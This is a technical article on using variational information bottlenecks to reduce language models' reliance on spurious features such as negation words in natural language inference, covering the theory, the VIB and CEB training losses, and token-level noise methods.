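# Variational information bottlenecks for limiting reliance on spurious features in language models

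## Spurious features and the information-bottleneck principle

A variational information bottleneck (VIB) is a method for training neural networks. The network turns each input into a noisy internal code and predicts from that code alone, and the training loss includes a penalty that grows with the amount of information the code retains about the input. Researchers at Google adapted the method to deep networks in 2016 from a 1999 idea in information theory. Language models are known to score well on test sets by relying on cues that have little to do with the task. A VIB might lead a model to discard such cues, because retaining them increases the penalty.

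Natural language inference (NLI) offers a simple example of this failure. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In widely used training sets, hypotheses with a negation word such as "not" or "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" far more often than other hypotheses. A model can therefore lower its training loss by checking for negation without comparing the sentences. Given the premise "The shop closed for the day at noon" and the hypothesis "The shop was not open at three", a model using this shortcut would predict "contradiction", although the premise implies the hypothesis.

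The negation word is a **spurious feature**, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes under a distribution shift. A **distribution shift** is a difference between the training data and the data the model later receives. A **core feature**, which some papers call invariant or causal, keeps the same relation to the label across all the settings of interest. Here, the core feature is whether the two sentences can both be true. A test set from the same source as the training set doesn't reveal reliance on a spurious feature, because the feature predicts the label there too, so researchers look at results on shifted data, called out-of-distribution results.

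Whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model will be used. If every sentence pair, in training and afterward, came from the same writers under the same instructions, negation would be good evidence. Negation therefore can't be identified as spurious from the training data alone.

### Information in bits

The bottleneck idea needs a way to say how much a feature tells about a label. Reduce the label Y to two values, contradiction or not, each with probability one half. Its entropy, the average uncertainty before anyone looks at the sentences, is

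H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) = 1 bit.

Let N record whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Suppose that half the hypotheses do, and that 80% of those are contradictions, compared with 20% of the rest (the figures are invented for simple arithmetic). The uncertainty about Y that remains after learning N is H(Y|N) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits. The amount by which knowing N reduces the uncertainty about Y is the **mutual information**, I(N;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|N) ≈ 0.28 bits. It is zero when the two variables are independent and never exceeds the entropy of either one.

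The same number comes out of a second quantity, the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, which measures how far a distribution p lies from a reference distribution q:

D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p log₂ (p/q).

It is never negative, it is zero only when p and q coincide, and it changes if p and q trade places. After a negation word the odds of contradiction are 0.8 to 0.2; beforehand they were even. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28 bits, and the case without a negation word gives the same figure by symmetry. The agreement is no accident. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between the distribution of the label after and before one learns the feature. Equivalently, it is the divergence between the joint distribution and what the joint distribution would be under independence:

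I(X;Y) = D_KL[p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y)].

A network computes a code Z from the input X. Since the encoder has no access to the label Y, p(z|x,y) = p(z|x), and the three variables form a **Markov chain**, Y–X–Z, in which Z carries information about Y only through X. The data processing inequality follows, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing can lose information about the label but cannot create any. A reversible transformation preserves all of this information, so mutual information does not distinguish a feature that is easy to read from one that is scrambled beyond practical use, a limitation that causes problems later.

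### The objective of 1999

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addresses a gap in the theory of lossy compression. The theory gives the smallest number of bits that a signal needs at a given level of distortion, but somebody must first choose a distortion function to define which errors matter. For speech, nobody knows the right one. The paper instead uses a second variable to define which information is relevant. A transcript of the spoken words has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so if the words are what matters, a good code for the sound keeps whatever helps to predict the words and drops the rest. If the speaker's identity is what matters, the same recording needs a different code.

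In the notation now common in deep learning, the task is to choose an encoder p(z|x) that maximizes

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

The first term is the information the code carries about the label. The second is a penalty of β for each bit of information the code carries about the input.

Papers differ in which term β weights. Tishby and colleagues minimized I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), where β weights the prediction term, so β = 0 maps every input to a single code and a very large β preserves every detail. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, moved β to the compression term and warned of the difference in a footnote. Both versions describe the same trade-off, and one β is the reciprocal of the other. From here on, a larger β always means more compression, whichever convention the cited paper uses.

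The best encoder has an instructive form. With β on the compression term, the 1999 solution reads

p(z|x) = [p(z) / K(x)] · exp(−(1/β) · D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]),

where K(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Each input goes mostly to codes whose label distribution resembles its own. Two sentence pairs with the same odds of contradiction have no reason to receive different codes, however different their wording. The converse matters more for spurious features: anything that moves the odds in the training data counts as relevant to some degree, and a negation word moves them.

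Papers often describe the ideal code as a **minimal sufficient statistic**. A statistic S(X) is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input has about the label, so that I(S(X);Y) = I(X;Y). The whole input is trivially sufficient. The minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest one, and it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, built an artificial task in which this statistic is easy to identify. Each input is 12 bits that represent points on a sphere, which gives 4,096 possible patterns. The label depends only on properties that stay the same when the sphere is rotated. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and a predictor needs only the group number, which carries at most 6 bits.

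Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, gives this as the reason for the bottleneck objective. The objective relaxes the ideal by allowing the encoder to be random and the code to capture only part of the available information about the label.

### Why it looked like a remedy

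Many methods against unwanted features require someone to name the feature first. Alemi and colleagues contrasted the bottleneck with the earlier variational fair autoencoder, whose user has to specify the "sensitive" parts of the input that the representation should ignore. They argued that a bottleneck can discover irrelevant parts by itself. This is attractive for text because any sizeable training set will contain shortcuts that nobody has looked for, in addition to known ones such as negation in NLI.

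The invented example shows how the discovery would work if we add a crude core feature C, an imperfect check on whether the two sentences conflict in meaning. C matches the label 90% of the time, negation matches it 80% of the time, and we assume the two features err independently. The possible codes then compare as follows.

| The code keeps | Bits about the label | Bits about the input | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.3 |
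| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negation only | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Core feature only | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.64 | 1.83 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

When β, the penalty per bit of input information, is small, the best code keeps both the core feature and negation. Negation adds only about 0.1 bits about the label beyond what the core feature supplies, but encoding it takes another 0.83 bits of input information. Once β passes roughly 0.13, the best code drops negation, without anyone having to identify it as spurious beforehand.

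The objective does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. If the 80% and 90% were swapped, so that negation was the better predictor in the training set, the same penalty would remove the core feature and keep the shortcut. The objective has no term for other settings, so the method relies on the core feature in the training data providing more information about the label for each bit retained. The two information terms are also intractable to compute for most deep networks, so the variational version replaces them with bounds.

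### Does ordinary training already compress?

An explicit penalty on irrelevant information would be redundant if networks discarded that information on their own. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that networks do something close to this. They trained small fully connected networks, with up to seven hidden layers narrowing from 12 units to 2, on the sphere task, and estimated at intervals during training how much information each layer retained about the input and the label. They reported two phases. In the first, shorter phase, the gradients point consistently in one direction and the layers gain information about the label. In the second, the random fluctuations of the gradients exceed their average, the weights move much like a diffusing particle, and the layers slowly lose information about the input. This compression phase took up most of the training time, and they believed it was largely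 responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

To get their numbers, they divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated the bin as the unit's value. The units used the tanh function, which flattens out at both ends. Both choices turned out to matter a great deal.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an update of a 2018 conference paper, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs, leaves positive ones unchanged, and is often the default in practice. The compression disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. In larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a different estimator also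 showed compression with tanh but not with ReLU.

A single hidden unit shows why. While its weight is small, the tanh function is nearly a straight line, so increasing the weight spreads the outputs over more bins and the estimate rises. As the weight keeps growing, almost every output lands near −1 or 1, so two bins hold nearly all of them and the estimate falls to about one bit. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so the outputs for half of its inputs keep spreading out and the estimate keeps rising. The same paper also presents evidence against the rest of the theory. Tanh networks compressed about as much when trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness that was supposed to drive the diffusion. The paper also found networks that generalized without compressing, and some that compressed but did not generalize.

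A worse problem underlies the dispute over activation functions. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the plotted quantity, I(X;Z), cannot change in a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation such as tanh. It is infinite for continuous inputs, and for a finite set of inputs it equals the input entropy under practically any weights, because different inputs map to different points, however close together. For the 4,096 patterns, it is 12 bits throughout training. Every rise and fall in the earlier plots was therefore an artefact of the bins, and narrower bins do flatten the curves. In the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) calls estimating this quantity in deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile".

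Goldfeld's group then added a little Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and measurement, which makes the information finite and meaningful. On MNIST, low levels of noise did little harm. A convolutional network made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 2,200 with 0.5. In noisy networks, information about the input does fall during training in some cases, when the representations of inputs from the same class form tight clusters that the noise blurs. The binned estimates had been tracking this clustering, so Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed a real geometric change rather than a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found new evidence that the clustering may not be what makes networks generalize.

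Later measurements have not established a general compression phase. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used bins that adapt to the range of each layer and found that some ReLU networks compress and others do not, depending on their random starting weights. The average over 50 starts shows no distinct phases. It did find compression with several other activation functions that do not flatten at both ends. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase in a noisy network, and the number of fitting and compressing stretches seemed to vary from layer to layer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in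 Language Models*, writes that the phase depends on the activation function and that estimation artefacts can mimic it.

Saxe and colleagues trained a network on some inputs that mattered for the task and some that did not. During training, information about the irrelevant inputs fell while information about the relevant ones rose, even though the total kept growing. Ordinary training can evidently suppress pure noise. But a spurious feature such as a negation word in NLI lowers the training loss, so the pressure that removes useless inputs does not act on it.

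### How much language models retain

The networks in this dispute are tiny by current standards. In *What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked a related question about three modern vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. Each model saw an image and a question such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?", and was told to answer in one word. The answer carries a single bit of information, so nearly everything in the image is irrelevant to it. The researchers then trained probes, mostly linear classifiers, to recover properties of the image from different places in the model.

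The residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, had lost very little information. A probe on the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B could tell whether a photograph contained a person with 94% balanced accuracy, against 50% for guessing, even when the question was about some other object. In computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, a probe on the same model recovered the colour of the object in question 85% of the time, against 12% for guessing, and estimated the number of background objects to within 0.6 on average.

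A language model's final output is a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the amount of irrelevant information a probe can recover depends on how many of these logits it reads. The two highest, in effect those for "yes" and "no", contained almost no irrelevant information: the person probe fell to 50% and the colour probe to 14%. With a few dozen more logits, the colour probe rose back to 84%, and with several hundred, the person probe reached 92%. The extra logits had no practical effect on the choice between "yes" and "no", but they show that the irrelevant information had reached the last layer.

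This does not prove that the models rely on irrelevant features, because a probe shows only that information is available in a representation. Fedzechkina and colleagues state explicitly that availability is not use. Measured only by the final yes or no, the models compressed rather well. Retaining other information is also not a defect in a general-purpose model, since the next question may be about the person or the colour. The bottleneck principle defines relevance by a particular target, and a general-purpose model has no single target. Residual connections also contribute to retention because they tend to carry information forward intact.

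When a pretrained language model is adapted to a single task, a classifier trained on its hidden states can use any property of the input that is recoverable from them. Ordinary training gives the classifier no reason to ignore a predictive property, even if it is spurious. This is the argument for explicitly penalizing the information that the representation keeps about the input. The dispute over compression also shows that such a penalty requires noise in the network itself, during training and not just during measurement, because the mutual information between the input and the representation in a deterministic network is either infinite or fixed.

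## Turning the principle into a training loss

Alemi and colleagues replaced each information term in the bottleneck objective, I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), with a bound that a network can evaluate on a batch of examples. They bounded the first term from below and the second from above, so the resulting expression never exceeds the true objective, and increasing it raises a guaranteed minimum for the true objective.

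### Two bounds

The information that the code carries about the label is

I(Z;Y) = E[log p(y|z)] + H(Y),

where E is the average over examples and their codes. The label entropy H(Y) depends only on the dataset, so training can ignore it. The difficulty lies in p(y|z), the true odds of each label given a code. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|z) = ∫ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) dx / p(z).

This needs the true label odds for every possible input, which are what the network is supposed to learn, and an integral over all inputs. A second network, the **decoder** q(y|z), supplies an estimate instead. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the estimate cannot on average give the labels a higher log-probability than the true odds do. Hence

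I(Z;Y) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y).

The first term on the right is the ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy, with its sign reversed.

The compression term is an average divergence too,

I(X;Z) = E[D_KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))].

The encoder defines p(z|x), so that part is known. But p(z), the distribution of codes over all inputs together, is a mixture with a component for every possible input. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution r(z) in its place, the **prior**, and chose a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. This substitution can only increase the average divergence:

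I(X;Z) ≤ E[D_KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

The right-hand side is the **rate**. Reversing the signs and averaging over N training examples gives the VIB loss,

(1/N) Σ { E[−log q(yₙ|z)] + β D_KL(p(z|xₙ) ‖ r(z)) }.

With β = 0, this is ordinary training with a noisy layer in the middle. If β = 1 and the decoder reconstructs the input instead of predicting a label, the formula gives the loss of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model.

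### How loose the bounds are

Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, wrote out the gap exactly. Apart from the constant H(Y), and with β on the compression term, the VIB loss exceeds the ideal one by

E[D_KL(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))] + β D_KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The gap is zero only if the decoder matches the true label probabilities and the prior matches the true distribution of codes. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* states the same condition. A better decoder shrinks the first term. If the prior is fixed, only the encoder can shrink the second, by bringing the overall distribution of its codes closer to a standard Gaussian.

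The second term can be large. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and the encoder places them at −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The code identifies the input, so I(X;Z) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the rate is 3.8 nats. If the encoder moves the codes to −1 and +1 and widens the noise to 0.3, the inputs remain almost perfectly distinguishable, yet the rate falls to about 1.25 nats. Training can therefore lower the penalty while removing almost no information, so an improvement under a VIB isn't by itself evidence that compression caused it.

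Alemi and colleagues suggested richer priors as future work, but the standard Gaussian is still used, for example in *Hyper-VIB* (2025), a method for sending compressed features over a communication channel. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) avoids the fixed prior by estimating the distribution of codes from each batch of training examples.

Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, explain the gap differently. The 1999 principle assumes that the label can influence the code only through the input. A deep VIB, as they model it, generates the label from the code, which assumes that the input influences the label only through the code. If the 1999 assumption fails, the lower bound on I(Z;Y) leaves out two non-negative terms, which measure how strongly the code and label depend on each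 other once the input is known. They argue that the variational method can therefore drop the 1999 assumption and search a wider set of distributions.

### One training step

For a code with K dimensions, the encoder outputs 2K numbers, which determine a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension. Standard deviations must be positive, so Alemi and colleagues passed the raw outputs for σ through the function log(1 + eᵃ). Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini (2023), in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, have the network output the logarithm of the variance, which also keeps σ positive. The following example shows one step with K = 1, β = 0.01 and invented numbers.

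1. The encoder reads the input x and outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.1.
2. The program draws ε = −0.5 from a standard Gaussian and computes z = μ + σε = 1.95.
3. The decoder reads z and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11.
4. The program computes the KL term directly from μ and σ. It is 3.8 nats, which adds 0.04 to the loss, for a total of about 0.14.
5. Backpropagation finds the gradient of this total for every weight in the decoder and the encoder, and the optimizer adjusts the weights.

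Step 2 is the **reparameterization trick**, which computes z as μ + σε so that all the randomness comes from ε. This makes z a differentiable function of the encoder's outputs. It rises by 1 for each unit increase in μ and by ε for each unit increase in σ. Backpropagation can therefore reach μ and σ, which it couldn't do if the program drew z directly from a Gaussian. One draw of ε per example is enough for an unbiased gradient.

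At test time, a user can draw one code, average the decoder's predictions over several draws, or drop the noise and use z = μ. Alemi and colleagues mostly averaged 12 draws, a number they say they chose arbitrarily. Setting σ to zero made no noticeable difference in their tests with adversarial images. But without noise the code is deterministic, so the limit on information no longer strictly applies, although the decoder never learned to use differences smaller than the training noise.

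### What precision costs

For one dimension with a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

| μ | σ | Cost in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 6.1 |

When μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every input, the code is pure noise and the KL penalty is zero. Moving the mean away from zero adds ½μ² to the penalty. Once σ is small, each further tenfold reduction in σ adds about 2.3 nats, because −½ ln σ² grows by ln 10. With independent noise in each dimension, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each dimension.

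The encoder therefore faces a trade-off in every dimension. As a rough model, let noise of size σ raise the expected cross-entropy by ½hσ², where h expresses how sharply the prediction depends on that dimension. Adding β times the KL term and setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

σ² = β / (β + h).

If the decoder ignores a dimension, h is zero and σ settles at 1. The mean also moves to 0, since any other value adds to the loss without improving prediction. At β = 0.01, a dimension with h = 1 ends up with σ ≈ 0.1, and one with h = 0.01 with σ ≈ 0.7. Training narrows the noise only where precision lowers the prediction loss. Because h comes from the training data, this applies to a negation word in NLI as much as to the meaning of the two sentences.

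When the codes over all inputs together match the prior, a dimension carries about −½ ln σ² nats of information, as *λ-VAE* (2026) derives for autoencoders. When they don't match, this estimate can be wrong. For example, a dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 for every input adds 1.8 nats to the KL penalty but carries no information, because every input produces the same distribution.

### The MNIST sweep

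Alemi and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST with a code of K = 256 dimensions and a decoder that was just a linear layer followed by a softmax. The lowest test error came at β = 10⁻³.

| Method | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 1.38% |
| Dropout | 1.34% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% |
| VIB, β = 10⁻³ | 1.13% |

On 10,000 test images, the VIB made 25 fewer errors than the ordinary network. Its lead over the other regularizers is less certain, because the confidence penalty had an error rate of 1.17% in the paper that introduced it. That is only four more errors than the VIB made, though the settings were slightly different. Alemi and colleagues claimed only that the VIB is a decent regularizer on its own.

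The sweep over β is more informative than the comparison. When β was very small, σ shrank toward zero, the network became nearly deterministic, and test error exceeded training error, the usual sign of overfitting. The best results fell between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², where the rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits. Above about 10⁻², the error rose sharply. The code then carried less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the image, too little to tell ten digits apart.

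The best codes thus had a rate of 3 to 30 times the minimum that the task requires. Because the rate is only an upper bound on the information about the image, we can't tell from it how much of the surplus was such information and how much was mismatch with the prior. A second experiment used ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, and applied the bottleneck to features from a pretrained network. Accuracy was 80.12% at β = 0.01 with a rate of about 45 bits, against 78.87% at β = 0 with more than 10,000 bits. The pretrained network's own classifier reached 80.4%, so the bottleneck discarded a great deal of information with almost no loss of accuracy, but it didn't improve on the original network.

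The code size K limits information less than its name suggests, because even one dimension can carry many bits if σ is small enough. Reducing K to 2 made MNIST classification worse and widened the gap between training and test results. The two-dimensional code still predicted well at β = 10⁻¹, ten times the value at which the larger code failed, so a β tuned for one code size may not suit another. Since unused dimensions add nothing to the compression penalty, these results favor choosing a generous K and using β to control compression.

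Most users choose β by training several models and comparing them on held-out data. *Exploring the Trade-Off in the Variational Information Bottleneck for Regression* proposes covering the whole range of β in a single training run. Alemi and colleagues noticed that the best β lay roughly where averaging over 12 draws stopped helping. This might make it possible to choose β from training data alone, though they didn't pursue the idea. None of these procedures addresses spurious features, because a model that relies on a shortcut can also score well on held-out data from the same source.

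### Collapse

If β is too large, the encoder maps every input to the prior, and the decoder's predictions no longer depend on the input. This **collapse** is appropriate when the input carries no information about the label. Herwana and Kadian (2022), in *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference*, trained a VIB on digit images that were independent of their labels, and the rate fell to zero.

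Collapse can also be optimal when the input is informative. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, notes that every dataset has a maximum ratio η of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z) that a code can achieve, and that η reaches 1 only when the input determines the label. If β exceeds η, every code that retains any information about the input scores below zero, so the optimum is the empty code, which scores zero. Noisy labels lower η. In *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020), VIB models were trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 with 20% label noise. They learned nothing until the compression weight fell below about 0.31, and then accuracy rose sharply.

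The data affect what a model learns first as β decreases. According to *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019), the threshold at which learning begins depends on the largest "conspicuous subset" of the examples, roughly a large group whose labels are predictable and differ from the overall mix. Hypotheses with negation words, which are mostly labeled "contradiction", seem to fit that description. If so, a model trained with a strong penalty could learn little besides the shortcut.

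Autoencoders show a similar threshold. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that collapse begins when the noise variance the decoder assumes exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. The KL term changes abruptly at that boundary. They conclude that collapse is more than an optimizer failure, so better optimization alone would not prevent it.

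The theory does not determine the starting value of σ, which is a practical choice. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues started with σ near 0.007, so the decoder at first received an almost noiseless code. By the formula above, with means near zero, the KL term is then about 4.5 nats per dimension, or some 1,150 nats over 256 dimensions. At β = 10⁻³, this adds about 1.15 to a cross-entropy that begins near 2.3. For ImageNet, they started with σ near 1.

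A very small β risks removing almost all the noise. The rough model above gives σ² ≈ β/h when β is small, so σ goes to zero with β. The code then approaches the deterministic case, where Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that only the number of dimensions still enforces any compression. But the rate doesn't always grow as the noise shrinks. Herwana and Kadian were surprised to see the variance keep falling even while their estimate of I(X;Z) went down. By the KL formula, this can happen if the means move toward zero fast enough to offset the narrower noise.

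### Penalizing only the surplus

The bottleneck objective rewards label information in one term and penalizes it in the other, because whatever the code knows about the label it also knows about the input. Fischer, a co-author of the VIB paper, separated the two. The chain rule of mutual information gives

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y),

which is what the code still reveals about the input to someone who already knows the label. His **conditional entropy bottleneck** (CEB) penalizes only this residual. Substituting it into the original objective gives

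I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) = (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y).

The two objectives are therefore equivalent for β below 1, and β = ½ weights the two terms equally. The CEB has the advantage that its penalty has a meaningful zero. A residual of zero means that further compression would lose label information, whereas a rate of 20 bits doesn't show how many of those bits are surplus.

The CEB replaces the single prior r(z) with a **backward encoder** b(z|y), which learns a separate distribution of codes for each label. Suppose the two inputs at −2 and +2 in the example have different labels. The backward encoder can place a narrow Gaussian at each point, which reduces the penalty from 3.8 nats to zero, the correct value of the residual. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes a simpler version by Fischer and Alemi, in which an existing classifier outputs the means and the variance stays at 1.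 The encoder can then make a distinction clearer only by moving the means farther apart.

Models trained with the CEB have outperformed VIB models in accuracy and in robustness to adversarial images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) describes the CEB as the tighter approximation to the bottleneck objective, which would explain the advantage. But later that year, Geiger and Fischer showed that either bound can be tighter, depending on how flexible the decoder, the prior and the backward encoder are. The VIB bound is at least as tight if its prior is flexible enough and the CEB's decoder has to agree with the CEB's backward encoder by Bayes' rule. Geiger and Fischer concluded that the CEB loss is either easier to optimize or a good loss even without justification from the bottleneck principle.

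*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) instead subtracts from the VIB loss either the label entropy or the entropy of the decoder's predictions, whichever is smaller. The label entropy is constant, so subtracting it has no effect on training. When the predictions have the lower entropy, the extra term rewards less confident predictions, much as the confidence penalty does.

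For spurious features, the change of objective makes no difference in principle, since the CEB has the same optimal codes as the original bottleneck.

### When the input determines the label

Both objectives have a more basic problem in ordinary classification. In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) considered the case where each input has exactly one label. This is true of nearly any training set without repeated inputs, even if people would disagree about some of the labels.

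In that case, a code can carry I(Z;Y) bits about the label without carrying anything else about the input, up to the maximum of H(Y). Since I(Z;Y) never exceeds I(X;Z) or H(Y), the score satisfies

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

for any β between 0 and 1, and a code that simply copies the label reaches this limit. The same code is therefore optimal at β = 0.01 and at β = 0.99, so β doesn't work as a dial. A little label noise hardly helps. If the label is within ε of being deterministic, all the optimal codes stay within a distance of order −ε log ε of that one solution.

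They confirmed this on MNIST with a two-unit bottleneck and a different estimator of I(X;Z). Varying β produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and total collapse. The solution collapsed at β ≈ 0.45 instead of the theoretical 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimization. Squaring the penalty, so that the objective is I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)², restored a gradual trade-off, with the ten digits merging into six clusters at β = 0.2 and three at β = 0.5.

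The merged clusters weren't meaningful. One run with three clusters put 1 in the first, 7 in the second and the other eight digits in the third, while other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. An even less useful code, which copies the label with some probability and otherwise outputs a constant, also lies on the optimal curve, although it compresses by discarding the label at random. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that finding useful representations requires some criterion besides the bottleneck objective.

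In a training set where every sentence pair occurs once, one encoder might compare the meanings of the two sentences, while another uses the shortcut of checking for negation and memorizes the exceptions. If both output the correct label every time, both codes carry exactly H(Y) bits about the input and about the label, and the ideal objective gives them the same score at every β. In the earlier invented example, β could determine which feature the code used only because just two features were available and both were imperfect. If training a VIB does favor the encoder that compares meanings, the cause must lie outside the ideal objective, such as in the Gaussian noise, the fixed prior, the architecture or the course of training.

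## Learned noise on individual tokens

The bottleneck objective does not specify where in a network to add noise. A text model can compress a whole sentence into one noisy vector or add noise to each token's vector separately. The second design seems well suited to blocking shortcuts that depend on a single word. For example, if training added heavy noise to the vector for "not" and little to the others, an NLI classifier could no longer use negation as a cue.

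### Two forms of token noise

In the Gaussian form, each token gets its own VIB. A small network takes the token's vector h and outputs μ and σ for each dimension, and the loss sums the KL terms over all tokens. If a token has μ = 0 and σ = 1 in every dimension, its distribution matches the prior, so its vector cannot inform the prediction.

The mixing form replaces part of the vector with noise:

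z = λh + (1 − λ)ε, with λ between 0 and 1.

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) used this mixing in image networks, and later work on text adopted it. The paper draws the noise ε from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the feature it replaces, so that the later layers of an already trained network receive values of about the size they received in training. For a feature h with mean 0 and variance 1, mixing is a special case of the Gaussian form, with mean λh and standard deviation 1 − λ.

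The capacity of one such dimension is easy to work out. The signal λh has variance λ² and the noise has variance (1 − λ)². If h is Gaussian, which is the most informative case for a given variance, then

I(h;z) = ½ log₂(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²).

| λ | Signal variance divided by noise variance | Bits passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 9,801 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
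| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1, a dimension carries almost no information, but a token vector has many dimensions. The standard version of BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, uses 768. With λ = 0.1 in all of them, the vector can still carry up to 6.8 bits, and marking whether a word is a negation takes at most one. The vector's capacity falls below one bit only when λ drops to about 0.04.

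The training loss slightly overstates these amounts because it compares z with a Gaussian of variance 1, while the variance of the mixture is λ² + (1 − λ)², which is only 0.5 at λ = 0.5. The average penalty is −λ(1 − λ) − ln(1 − λ) nats per dimension. This is 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9, almost exactly the true capacity, and 0.022 bits at λ = 0.1, about two and a half times the true capacity.

### Noise as part of training

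Some designs train the noise together with the model that makes the predictions, so they can change which features that model uses. Li and Eisner (2019), in *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*, did this for dependency parsing, the task of finding which other word each word in a sentence depends on and in what grammatical role. They left ELMo, a pretrained language model, unchanged and trained an encoder and a parser together. The encoder turned each 1,024-dimensional ELMo vector into a 256-dimensional Gaussian, and the parser read samples from these Gaussians.

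One baseline was the same network with σ fixed at zero, which isolates the effect of the noise. In English, the parser got 82.4% of the words right with uncompressed vectors, 83.9% with the noiseless encoder and 85.1% with learned noise. Learned noise was significantly better than the noiseless encoder in six of the nine languages tested, by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points, and about level with it in Hindi, Spanish and Italian.

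They also checked what the noise had removed by training a classifier to recover a word's stem from its mean vector. Under light compression, the classifier's error rate could be below 15%. At β = 0.01, it was 89% for vectors from ELMo's second layer and 66% for those from the first. The vectors still encoded much of a word's grammatical role but had lost most of the information about which word it was. This is good evidence that learned noise discards information the task doesn't need. It isn't evidence that the noise removes spurious features, because those do help with the training task and the test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences.

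Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, replaced Gaussian noise with a random choice to keep or drop each word. A small network takes the word's embedding and outputs the probability of keeping it. During training, the model draws a mask from these probabilities and sets the embeddings of dropped words to zero. A yes-or-no draw has no useful gradient, so they used a continuous approximation. They trained the mask with three kinds of classifier (a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT) on seven tasks such as sentiment and topic classification.

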